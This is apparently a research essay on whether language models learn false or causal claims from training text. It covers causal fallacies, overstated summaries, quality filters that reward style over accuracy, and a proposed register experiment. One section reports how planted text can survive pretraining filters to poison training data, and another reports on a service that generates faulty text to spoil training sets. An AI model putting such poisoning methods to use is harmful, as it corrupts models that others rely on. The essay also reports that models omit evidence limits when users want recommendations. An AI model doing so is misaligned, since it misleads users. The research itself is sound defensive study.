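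- **After a reversal:** if training makes novels more reliable than newspapers, as Li and colleagues did, the model should also start to prefer a novel's version when both are in its prompt.
- **After an intervention:** weakening the cue inside a model should reduce its effect on later training as well as on its answers to prompts.

Some of the tools for the last test already exist. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to the user, and the model also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools. Someone could train the original and altered models on two versions of the same false documents, one with credible sources and one without. But the test requires that credible sources affect what the original model learns, and they made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' documents, so register may be a better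 cue to test.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these links. *Whose Facts Win?* argues that models learn people's judgments of credibility from training data, and Khan and colleagues suggest that shared web text may explain why different models prefer similar sources. Both studies address where the preferences came from, but neither tested whether those preferences affect what a model learns next.

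## Do models learn cause and effect from text that only suggests it?

Fine-tuned models can infer that one event caused another based only on their order. Several models from the first half of 2026 also present associations as causal when they summarize research or give business advice. But the fine-tuning experiments varied what the text reported, not its register, and there is little evidence so far that scientific style causes these errors.

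### Truth, causal wording and causal grounds

*Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania web page about overstatement in research, gives two versions of an example finding. In the careful version, among 80 undergraduates, heavier social media users had slightly higher anxiety scores. In the overstated version, social media causes anxiety and explains the steep rise in young people's mental health disorders.

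The careful version could be true even if social media had no effect, since anxious students may simply spend more time online. With $X$ for heavy use and $Y$ for anxiety, it reports that

$$P(Y \mid X) > P(Y \mid \text{not } X)$$

while the causal claim is that

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) > P(Y \mid do(\text{not } X))$$

Here $do(X)$ means that someone sets the amount of use, for example by assigning it to students at random, instead of observing who already uses social media heavily. A text gives grounds for the causal claim if it reports evidence about the second inequality, such as the results of a randomized trial. A report of a trial can give these grounds without using the word "causes", and the word alone doesn't provide them. For example, a poster that says smoking causes lung cancer makes a true causal claim but gives no grounds for it.

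Confusing correlation with causation has misled doctors as well as students. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the Nurses' Health Study linked estrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomized trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. The association in the data was not grounds for expecting the therapy to protect anyone.

### A hundred invented events

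Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether a model can infer causes that its training text never states. They invented 100 events with names like "event7" and a hidden scheme of which events caused which. They used the scheme to generate passages that gave only the order in which events happened, whether events happened in the same place, or what would have happened without one of them. Each training set had 36,000 passages, and the main model was LLaMA-2-7B with a low-rank adapter.

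The first models trained on time order alone. For pairs in which X caused Y in the hidden scheme, the researchers compared the probabilities of three statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. The table shows how often the models picked "X causes Y", which random guessing would pick 33.3 percent of the time. X happened before Y in every case, and only the order of the names varied.

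| Training sentences | Test names the cause first, "X causes Y" (%) | Test names the effect first, "Y is caused by X" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59 | 1.85 |
| "Y followed X" | 0 | 100 |

Joshi and colleagues call this a position heuristic, meaning that the model treats the event named first as the cause. That description fits the results for test sentences with the cause first. But when the effect came first, the model trained on "event7 preceded event28" almost always preferred "event7 is caused by event28", which makes event7 the effect. The model seems to have kept the names in the order it saw in training, regardless of which event the sentence presented as the cause.

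Two further results support this narrower reading. When the test sentences used both orders, the model trained on "X preceded Y" chose X as the cause only 23.14 percent of the time, which is below chance. It also showed the same dependence on order with non-causal sentences, such as "X is related to Y". The scoring method helps explain this dependence because it used the probability of each statement's last word, which was always an event's name. A model could therefore do well just by learning that "event28" tends to come after "event7".

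Mixing "X preceded Y" with "Y followed X" in the training text removes the consistent order the model was using. The model relied less on position even when only a tenth of the sentences had the less common order. Without this mixing, larger Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters) did no better.

Ordinary text also tends slightly to name causes before effects. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large open collection of training text, for 40 familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and lung cancer. When both terms appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77 percent of the time.

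The order in which a prompt presents causes and effects can also affect models' answers. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that models identify causes well when a story tells its events in causal order, and less well otherwise. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), naming the effect before the cause significantly lowered some models' performance, especially when the text only implied the causal link.

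### From "before" to "because"

Once the names appeared in mixed order, the models did learn something about time. They also made a different mistake, the post hoc fallacy of concluding that an earlier event caused a later one. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on each kind of relation. The chance level depends on whether the test had two or three options.

| Training text | Conclusion | Does the text support it? | Model chose it (%) | Chance (%) |
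|---|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | Yes | 76.85 | 50 |
| X happened before Y | X caused Y | No | 71.29 | 50 |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | Yes, leaving aside indirect causes | 84.5 | 33.3 |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | Yes | 28.70 | 33.3 |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | Yes | 53.5 | 50 |

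Only the counterfactual training sentences gave grounds for concluding that X caused Y, and the model did slightly worse than chance with them. It drew that conclusion much more often from the order of events, which doesn't justify it. The counterfactual sentences were awkward questions followed by "yes" or "no", which may have made them harder to learn from, but larger models still couldn't infer causes from them.

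On the test with three options, models made the post hoc error more often than the chance level of 33.3 percent at every size from 7 to 70 billion weights, and the error rate grew with size. However, 50 percent is a fairer baseline, because a model that correctly ruled out "Y causes X" and then guessed between the other two options would choose "X causes Y" half the time. The 71.29 percent in the table is better evidence of the fallacy because it comes from a test with two options, "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y".

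*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models can tell when one statement explains another. Larger models recognized more real explanations, but they were also more likely to treat one statement as explaining another just because the two overlapped in meaning.

Joshi and colleagues were able to correct the post hoc error with further fine-tuning. For some pairs, they added explicit statements such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". But these pairs were all causal in the hidden scheme, and the text gave no grounds for either answer. The right answer was that the text doesn't settle the matter, which was not among the options. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to deny causes by default instead of assuming them.

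Such fixes may not carry over to new text. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models to judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The models' performance fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the correlations or renamed the variables.

### How current models summarize research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the invented-events experiment on a current model. Recent studies instead give already trained models a correlational finding in a prompt and check whether they present it as causal.

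Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the largest such study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Silicon Canals, they took 28 abstracts from leading journals that used causal language about cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single point in time and normally can't establish a cause. They made several versions of each and asked people and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to summarize them.

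| Version of the abstract | Causal summaries by people (%) | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3 | 99.3 |
| Original, with a note that the study could not establish causality on its own | 64.2 | 41.7 |
| Original, with the note and "AI" feedback on the problem | 59.4 | 30.3 |
| Rewritten to report only associations | 49.6 | 89.8 |

Removing the causal wording from abstracts helped people most but made little difference to GPT-4.1, which still wrote causal summaries of nine in ten abstracts that made no causal claim. So the model wasn't just repeating the abstracts' wording. An explicit note about the study's limits helped GPT-4.1 far more, which suggests that it could use information about whether a study supports a causal claim when someone pointed it out.

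People may summarize a finding in causal terms without believing that it is causal. When the researchers asked participants indirectly whether changing one factor would change the other, the different versions had no clear effect on their answers.

The team then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 articles each. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the findings' real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the original abstracts did. When the prompt asked for caution, the rate of unhedged causal claims averaged 5 percent, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. Giving the models the full articles made no detectable difference. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, also reports that some prompts strengthen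 causal claims and others weaken them.

A request for accuracy may not work as well as a request for caution. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) analyzed nearly 5,000 summaries and found that most models broadened the original claims. For example, a treatment that "was effective in this study" became one that "is effective", according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Asking for accuracy made the chatbots exaggerate more often. The 2025 study measured how widely the summaries applied a claim, not whether they presented it as causal, so the two results don't conflict.

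Models, at least older ones, also sometimes turn correlations into causal claims when they write headlines. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, had three models write headlines for 100 abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. About a third of the headlines from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro were causal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, similar to the 22 percent that earlier research found in press releases written by people. Some headlines were obvious jokes ("Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power"), so the rates may overstate how often the models would make this mistake with a serious finding.

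### Caution that depends on the question

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models the same statistics in an academic and a practical setting. In one of six scenarios, companies that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because companies that wanted fewer meetings were the ones that adopted the agents. A reply counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem like this one or explained what comparison would be needed. Each model gave 60 replies in each setting.

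| Model | Cautious in academic setting (%) | Cautious in practical setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 |

The model seems more cautious with the academic prompt, not less, but this may be due less to the academic style than to the prompt's request to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In a second experiment, Okumura asked the model to reconsider each practical answer from that same perspective, and between 73.3 and 100 percent of the new answers were cautious.

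Within the practical setting, caution also depended on what the user asked. In the one scenario where the user asked how the company should judge the evidence, 34 of 40 replies were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 in the five where the user asked for a plan or for help presenting one. Okumura noticed this pattern afterwards and did not design the experiment to test it, but it fits the idea that models can identify the limits of the evidence and leave them out when the user wants a recommendation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the replies, including its own. Okumura's blind scores for 50 of them agreed with Claude's 90 percent of the time.

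### Is the training text to blame?

Models have many overstated causal claims to learn from. Isch and colleagues ran a trained classifier on 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles and found that 46.3 percent used causal language about their results in the title or abstract. The rate was about 20 percent until 2000 and over 60 percent by 2024. It was 54.4 percent in the more highly ranked journals and 43.3 percent in the rest. A model would therefore be wrong to treat a journal's prestige as a sign that its causal claims are sound, at least for studies of this kind.

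The pattern also appears outside social science. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found causal claims in 31 percent of 81,132 conclusions in abstracts. Claims can also get stronger when one text cites another. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2 percent of the statements in diabetes guidelines either made stronger causal claims than the studies they cited or did not match them.

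Models learn causal claims that they see often. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, counted causal statements in Dolma, the training text of the open model OLMo. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. OLMo was more accurate about relations that appeared more often in Dolma, and less confident about those that also appeared in reverse.

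To check that frequency was responsible, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted sentences about them into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times each and fine-tuned OLMo on those documents. Accuracy again rose with frequency. The documents gave no grounds for any of these relations, so repeating a causal statement was enough for the model to learn it.

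That explains how a model could learn a particular overstated claim, but not why GPT-4.1 adds causes to abstracts that don't mention them. It may have learned from press releases and news stories that a summary of research is usually more causal than the research itself. Okumura suggests another source, the later training that rewards assistants for being helpful. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it could separate these explanations, as could training two models on text with and without the overstated claims, but none of these studies did either.

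### Scientific style and causal mistakes

Models can infer a cause where there is none even when the input contains no scientific prose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three older models plain lists showing whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective), the median ratings of the treatment were 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models may have been avoiding the ends of the scale, but that alone can't explain ratings as high as GPT-4o-mini's.

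Overstated wording in a scientific text can mislead models further. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compared medical abstracts with and without "spin", which is wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. Models were good at detecting spin, but it influenced their view of the treatment more than it influenced human experts. Both versions were medical abstracts, so this effect came from how strongly they stated their claims rather than from their register.

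The evidence that models mistake associations for causes is much stronger than the evidence that scientific wording leads them to do so. Joshi and colleagues' training passages were all in the same bare style, and the summary experiments used only research articles. Wording can matter in training. For example, small models learned a false story about the Australian bushfires from the phrase "arrests for arson". But no published experiment appears to have trained models on the same association written both as an abstract and as a forum post, and then asked them about cause and effect.

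## Do quality filters remove false web text or reward good style?

Before training a model, developers discard most of their web text, using programs that score each page for quality. The common filters respond to a page's style and subject but don't check whether its claims are true. Some newer filters are meant to assess accuracy, but it isn't yet clear that they keep false claims out.

### How a filter learns what quality is

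FineWeb-Edu is a training collection that its developers selected from FineWeb, a larger set of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. They built the filter in the usual way:

1. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) names the grader as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model.
2. A much smaller classifier trains on these grades until it can predict them. Running the large model over the whole web would cost too much.
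3. The classifier scores every page, and the developers drop pages below a threshold, usually 3.

A threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 8.3 percent of FineWeb's tokens from before 2022 scored at least 3, compared with 9.7 percent of those from later.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reproduces the grading instructions. A page gets its first point for basic information on an educational topic, and further points for coherence, relevance to school subjects and a "clear and consistent writing style". The instructions include no criterion for factual accuracy. The large model might still mark down an obvious falsehood as poor teaching material, but it is unlikely to mark down a plausible claim about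 fennel and night vision. The small classifier is even less likely to detect the error, because it has only 110 million weights and reads at most 512 tokens at a time.

### The same information in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much these filters respond to presentation. They had a language model reword 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10 percent of the original length. Three filters then scored both versions.

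| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Pages that newly passed at 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5 |

The last column counts pages that scored 2 or lower before the rewording. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7 percent instead of 6. Either would be a large addition, since this filter normally keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens.

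The effect varied widely between pages. Rewording turned a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips into an article about "a notable cup of tea" and raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the threshold. The score of a teaching resource on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed. On average, the reworded versions scored higher in each of 26 subject areas.

The rewording sometimes changed more than the style. The new version of the binary code page ends by calling the resource ideal for educators, which is close to what the filter selects for, although that page's score didn't rise. The experiment also didn't test another tidy style, so it can't show whether the filters favor Wikipedia's style in particular or any clean rewriting by a language model.

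Three students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. This suggests that the small classifiers learn from grades that are too generous. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. They also don't give separate human ratings for the original and reworded versions, so people might have preferred the reworded pages too.

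This kind of rewording could help both true and false pages enter a training set. The forum post about fennel would be more likely to be included if someone rewrote it as an encyclopedia entry, and so would a post that correctly said fennel does nothing for night vision.

### Why filtering still improves test scores

Another common filter has no grades to learn from. Its classifier instead learns to distinguish a small set of trusted text from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied what such a filter selects. An ideal classifier of this kind would give page $x$ the score

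$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)}$$

where $p_T(x)$ is how probable the page is in the trusted set and $p_W(x)$ is how probable it is on the web. If a kind of page is three times as probable in the trusted set, it scores 0.75. A page can therefore score well by being unlike most web text, even if it isn't typical of the trusted set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter filtering usually improved their scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most of the trusted sets, the strictest filtering made the models worse at predicting the trusted text, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

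To explain this, the researchers divided one trusted set into ten groups by the filter's own scores. As filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one, so the filter had in effect rejected part of the trusted set. The top group was also closest in content to the science questions, which is how filtering can improve test scores without making the training text more like the trusted text overall.

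Text selected by a filter can be better for training than the trusted text the filter learned from. In one experiment, researchers used a filter to select the top 20 percent of a web collection. A model trained directly on that selection scored 50.1 percent. The researchers also used the selection as the trusted text for training a second filter, and kept only the top 1 percent of pages. A model trained on those pages scored 53.8 percent. Some of this gain may come from keeping a much smaller share of the web.

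Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the filter's quality ranking holds up more generally. A model trained on clean text might outperform one trained on dirty text, even when both are tested on dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This was mostly true when "dirty" meant that some documents had their tokens shuffled, but it was not generally true of the datasets that the filter ranked as better and worse. They conclude that quality, as the filter measures it, is closely related to similarity in style or subject.

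Higher test scores after filtering are therefore weak evidence that a filter removes false claims. A model can do better on science questions because it has seen more science, even if some of that science is wrong. A classifier trained this way would also probably give nearly the same score to an abstract reporting that fennel improves night vision and one reporting that it doesn't, because the two are so similar.

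### Do false pages pass as often as true ones?

The direct test would put matched true and false pages through a filter and measure

$$D = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false, style}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true, style})$$

for each style. No published study appears to have done this, but two have come close.

The older paper, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and other selected pages from ordinary web text. It then used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With so many articles, that p-value means the share of articles below any given score differed between the groups by at most about 2 percentage points.

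That is good evidence that this filter could not distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. But unreliable outlets also publish true articles, and the researchers didn't match the articles for style. The filter did respond to style. Among opinion pieces from school newspapers, after adjustment for topic, its estimated probability that a piece was high quality was about 5 percentage points lower for pieces that used "I", "we" or "you", and about 9 points higher for pieces that were twice as long.

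*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined output from a service that generates fluent but faulty text and code to spoil AI training data. Three people checked a sample and found errors in 69.6 percent of the texts and 66.5 percent of the code files. The FineWeb-Edu classifier still gave the texts an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave ordinary FineWeb pages. Most of the faulty texts read like technical documentation, so their subject and format may explain the higher score.

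The code results are more informative because they compare files from the same source. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6 percent of the service's files and 95.0 percent of real ones. Of the files it kept, 65.2 percent had errors, almost the same share as before filtering. The text pipelines removed much more, but mostly for formatting, and Zhang and colleagues found none that removed a text for its errors.

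Even a filter that ignores truth could reduce false text if most false pages are badly written. It would also change the register of what remains. Suppose that 100 abstracts and 900 forum posts make the false claim about fennel, and a filter keeps half of the abstracts and 2 percent of the posts. The number of false pages falls from 1,000 to 68, but the share that are abstracts rises from 10 to 74 percent. If models learn somewhat more readily from formal text, as Li and colleagues found, the average false page left after filtering would have more effect than the average one before.

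Developers may also filter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that sufficiently large models, when trained for long enough, predicted other text better after training on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions of it. The paper did not measure whether the models' answers were true. It estimates that training on a full web crawl without filtering would become the better choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which it puts at about 2,000 times the largest training runs.

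Mohri and colleagues argue that false text that looks high-quality is rare, though they recognize that it could still be harmful. As a brief check, they searched web pages for keywords from exam questions in four subjects, then had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. In medical genetics, for example, each question had an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones. But exam questions usually have settled answers, so we can infer little from this about health myths or overstated research findings, where false pages could be much more common.

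### Text that someone plants on purpose

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether text that outsiders add to other people's web pages could reach a training set. They worked with saved copies of pages, not live websites, and estimated the chance as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page allows it}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{survives filtering})$$

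After a program extracted the words from each page, 5.5 percent of the remaining planted text survived filtering, compared with 7.2 percent of ordinary text that visitors had added to similar pages. The researchers did not consider this small difference significant. Multiplying all three probabilities gives an overall chance of 0.13 percent for a randomly chosen page, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.

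The filters score whole pages, and many pages failed basic checks on format or language, so a low survival rate doesn't mean that the filters recognized the planted text. Of the pages that reached the quality classifier, 47.1 percent passed. One page passed even with an added claim that gravity does not exist in Australia. Repeatedly revising planted text using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve its survival, perhaps because most of a page's score comes from the rest of the page.

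Some developers use language models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted content by having a model paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent of documents, but claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 percent. Because Wikipedia-style rewording also tends to raise a page's quality score, it could leave a false claim intact and make a filter more likely to keep the page.

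These estimates come from one open set of filters, and companies may use others. The effect of text that passes the filters also depends on how much of it a model trains on and what else the model learns.

### Filters that try to judge accuracy

Some newer datasets include a label for accuracy. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, gives each of 23.6 billion web documents twelve labels, including "technical correctness". As with FineWeb-Edu, a large model labeled a sample and a small one learned to imitate its labels.

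Correctness was the hardest label to apply consistently. Essential AI compared the large model's labels with those of two other language models, using a measure that adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The large model scored 0.52 on correctness, the lowest of its twelve labels, compared with 0.88 for broad subject. The small model scored 0.72. These scores measure agreement with other language models, not with people or checked facts, so if all the models labelled a false claim as correct, that would count as agreement.

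Essential AI also selected medical pages that were scientific, showed reasoning and had a good correctness label. A model trained further on these pages averaged 37.0 percent on five medical tests, about the same as the 37.2 percent for one trained further on a general web collection. The average rose to 40.4 percent only after the researchers added the general collection's own quality filter. They didn't test the correctness label alone, so it's unclear whether the label helped.

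In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate web text on 14 qualities, including accuracy. A small model trained on text selected by these ratings scored 0.4 to 4.3 percent higher on tests than one trained on text selected for educational value. The best results came from an overall rating that combined the qualities, so they don't show that the accuracy rating kept false claims out. The rating model agreed with people more than 95 percent of the time, but on only 20 documents. The researchers had chosen these to be clearly good or clearly bad, which made them much easier to rate than a well-written false abstract would be.

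Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on the $\kappa$ scale, while the checkers agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar measure. Today's leading models may do better, but using them to check every page of a web crawl would be expensive.

Checking where a text came from could take less work than checking every claim. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can add text without an account, and treating visitors' additions separately from the main article, but they haven't tested either idea. Such a filter might remove a false claim a stranger added to a page, but it wouldn't catch errors by trusted authors. Favoring prestigious journals could let in more overstated causal claims, since Isch and colleagues found them more often there.

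## What experiment would separate learning a style from learning a claim?

Comparing the beliefs of a model trained on abstracts with those of a model trained on forum posts would not separate the effect of style from the effect of content, because abstracts and forum posts usually contain different information. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, had this problem with Québec French. They trained nine models further on 30 million tokens of either formal text (literature, encyclopedia articles and news) or informal text (mostly web forums). When the models had to pick the meanings of regional expressions, they scored an average of 5.3 points higher after training on the formal text.

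The advantage of formal text may have come from its content rather than its register. The researchers removed one kind of text at a time from a mixed training set. Without literature, one model's score fell from 33.7 to 28.3, close to the 27.5 it had scored before any of this training. Without Wikipedia articles, which are also formal and twice as plentiful, it scored 33.8. The researchers suspect that older literary works contain more of the expressions in the test.

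An experiment on false claims could avoid this problem by presenting every claim in every register. No one appears to have run the full experiment, so the results in the worked examples are invented.

### Twelve versions of each claim

The main experiment would vary three things independently:

- **Truth:** the false claim or a matched true one.
- **Register:** a scientific report, a news article or a casual post.
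- **Source marker:** a named source or none.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of each claim. The named source should be the same in all three registers and appear at the same point in the text. If the abstracts cited a journal and the posts cited a friend, register and source would change together. *Whose Facts Win?* kept style out of its prompts, so it did not test how style and source credibility interact. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), another study of prompts, crossed similar factors by varying how a source presented its estimate independently of how many other sources agreed with it.

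Each training run would include each of the 100 claims in only one version, so eight or nine claims would appear in each version. In the first run, the fennel claim might be false, scientific and attributed to a journal. In the next, it might be true, casual and unattributed. After 12 runs, every claim would have appeared once in every version, so no register would have had an easier set of claims.

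Mixing the versions within a run has two other benefits. If one run produces a model that agrees with almost anything, its answers shift for all three registers, so the comparison between them is mostly unaffected. And because half of the claims in each register are false, the experiment itself shouldn't train the model to treat one register as more reliable. But the claims might interfere with one another. Training on one claim at a time, as Slocum and colleagues did, would prevent this but would take 1,200 runs instead of 12.

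The fennel claim is a useful illustration but would be a poor choice for the experiment, because its true version is a denial, that fennel does nothing for night vision, and a model may learn a denial less well than an affirmation. Claims with two affirmative versions would be better, such as cakes baking at 350°F or 450°F.

### The style without the claim, and the claim without the style

Some models should train on true scientific text about unrelated subjects, equal in length to the documents in the main experiment. If these models then agreed more often that fennel sharpens night vision, the scientific style would have changed how they answer questions without teaching them anything about fennel.

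In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) showed how large this kind of effect can be. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write documents about them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text that made up 95 percent of the training samples. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent for events it had read about, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 percent, for events it had never read about.

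Badly chosen wrong options may explain part of this. Nearly a third of the questions had "Western and Eastern" as an option, even some that asked for a person's name. A model could do better just by learning what kind of answer to expect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly general patterns in the documents, not individual facts. Without the questions about unseen events, the whole improvement would have looked like factual learning.

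Other models should train on bare claims, written in short, plain sentences with no recognizable register. Suppose belief is higher after training on scientific reports than on casual posts. If belief after training on bare claims is as high as after the reports, the casual style is probably making the claim harder to learn. If it is only as high as after the posts, the scientific style is probably making the claim easier to learn.

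The experiment would need to word each bare claim in many different ways. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on structured outlines of the invented events, accuracy improved less than with full documents, even though the models memorized most of the outlines. But the training data had only about 66 outlines, so the models saw each one far more often than they saw any document. This lack of variety, rather than the plain style, may explain the smaller improvement.

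### Making scientific text unreliable

To test whether models treat scientific style as a sign of truth, researchers could vary how often text in that style is true. This part of the experiment would follow the two stages that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used with random tags.

In the first stage, two copies of a model would train on a separate set of claims, along with neutral questions and answers that show whether each claim is true. For the first copy, the scientific reports would contradict those answers and the casual posts would agree with them. For the second, both kinds of text would be right half the time. Both copies would then go through the main experiment with new claims. The second copy is needed as a control because the first stage might change how a model learns later, regardless of what it teaches about reliability.

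The second stage should also include a register missing from the first, such as textbook prose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model sometimes learned more from a new tag than from one that had always been reliable. A new register would help show whether the model had learned to discount scientific reports or favor casual posts.

### Calculating the register effect

Let $B(t, r)$ be the belief rate after training on documents with truth value $t$ in register $r$. With $F$ for false, $T$ for true, $S$ for scientific and $C$ for casual, the register effect is

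$$R = \big[B(F,S) - B(T,S)\big] - \big[B(F,C) - B(T,C)\big]$$

Each bracket is the rise in false belief over the matched truthful control in one register. Suppose that models give the false answer 62 percent of the time after false scientific reports and 4 percent after true ones. For casual posts, the figures are 50 and 6 percent. Then

$$R = (0.62 - 0.04) - (0.50 - 0.06) = 0.14$$

Subtracting the controls makes little difference here, since the gap between the false reports and false posts was already 0.12 before subtraction. But if the control rates were 0.20 for the reports and 0.08 for the posts, both brackets would equal 0.42 and the register effect would be zero. In that case, training on scientific text would have made the false answer more common even when the text was true.

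In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model trained on false statements about capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model on a broad knowledge exam. But it scored only 0.31 points below a matched model trained on true statements about capitals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without that control, the false statements would have seemed to cause the whole loss.

The size of the register effect also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the invented results give

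$$(0.49 + 3.18) - (0 + 2.75) = 0.92$$

Nearly half of this comes from the small difference between the controls, 4 percent compared with 6, because log-odds magnify differences between percentages near zero. A few odd answers from the control models could therefore change the result considerably. Researchers should choose their main scale before seeing the data and report the other as a check.

The same calculation gives the effect of source markers when "named" and "none" replace the two registers. Comparing the register effect with and without a named source would show whether a journal's name adds more to a forum post than to an abstract, which already sounds authoritative.

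### How many claims are enough

Register will matter more for some claims than for others. If $R$ has a standard deviation of 0.30 between claims, the standard error of its average over 100 claims is

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.03$$

An average effect of 0.14 would be clearly different from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.20. An effect of 0.05 might not be detected, because its interval would be about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes zero. The experiment would need about 280 claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

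Repeating the training with different random seeds, which change details such as document order, also reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. Suppose the standard deviation would be 0.20 without chance variation between runs. Averaging five runs per condition would then reduce the standard error from 0.03 to about 0.022. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.02, because the claims themselves differ. Asking more questions about the same 100 claims has a similar limit.

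Comparing two register effects takes more data than measuring one. For example, the effect might be 0.14 in the copy for which both registers had been equally reliable and 0.01 in the copy for which scientific text had been unreliable. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the difference of 0.13 would have a standard error of about 0.04. A difference that large would still be clear, but a fall from 0.14 to 0.08 would not be.

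### Keeping the claim the same in every register

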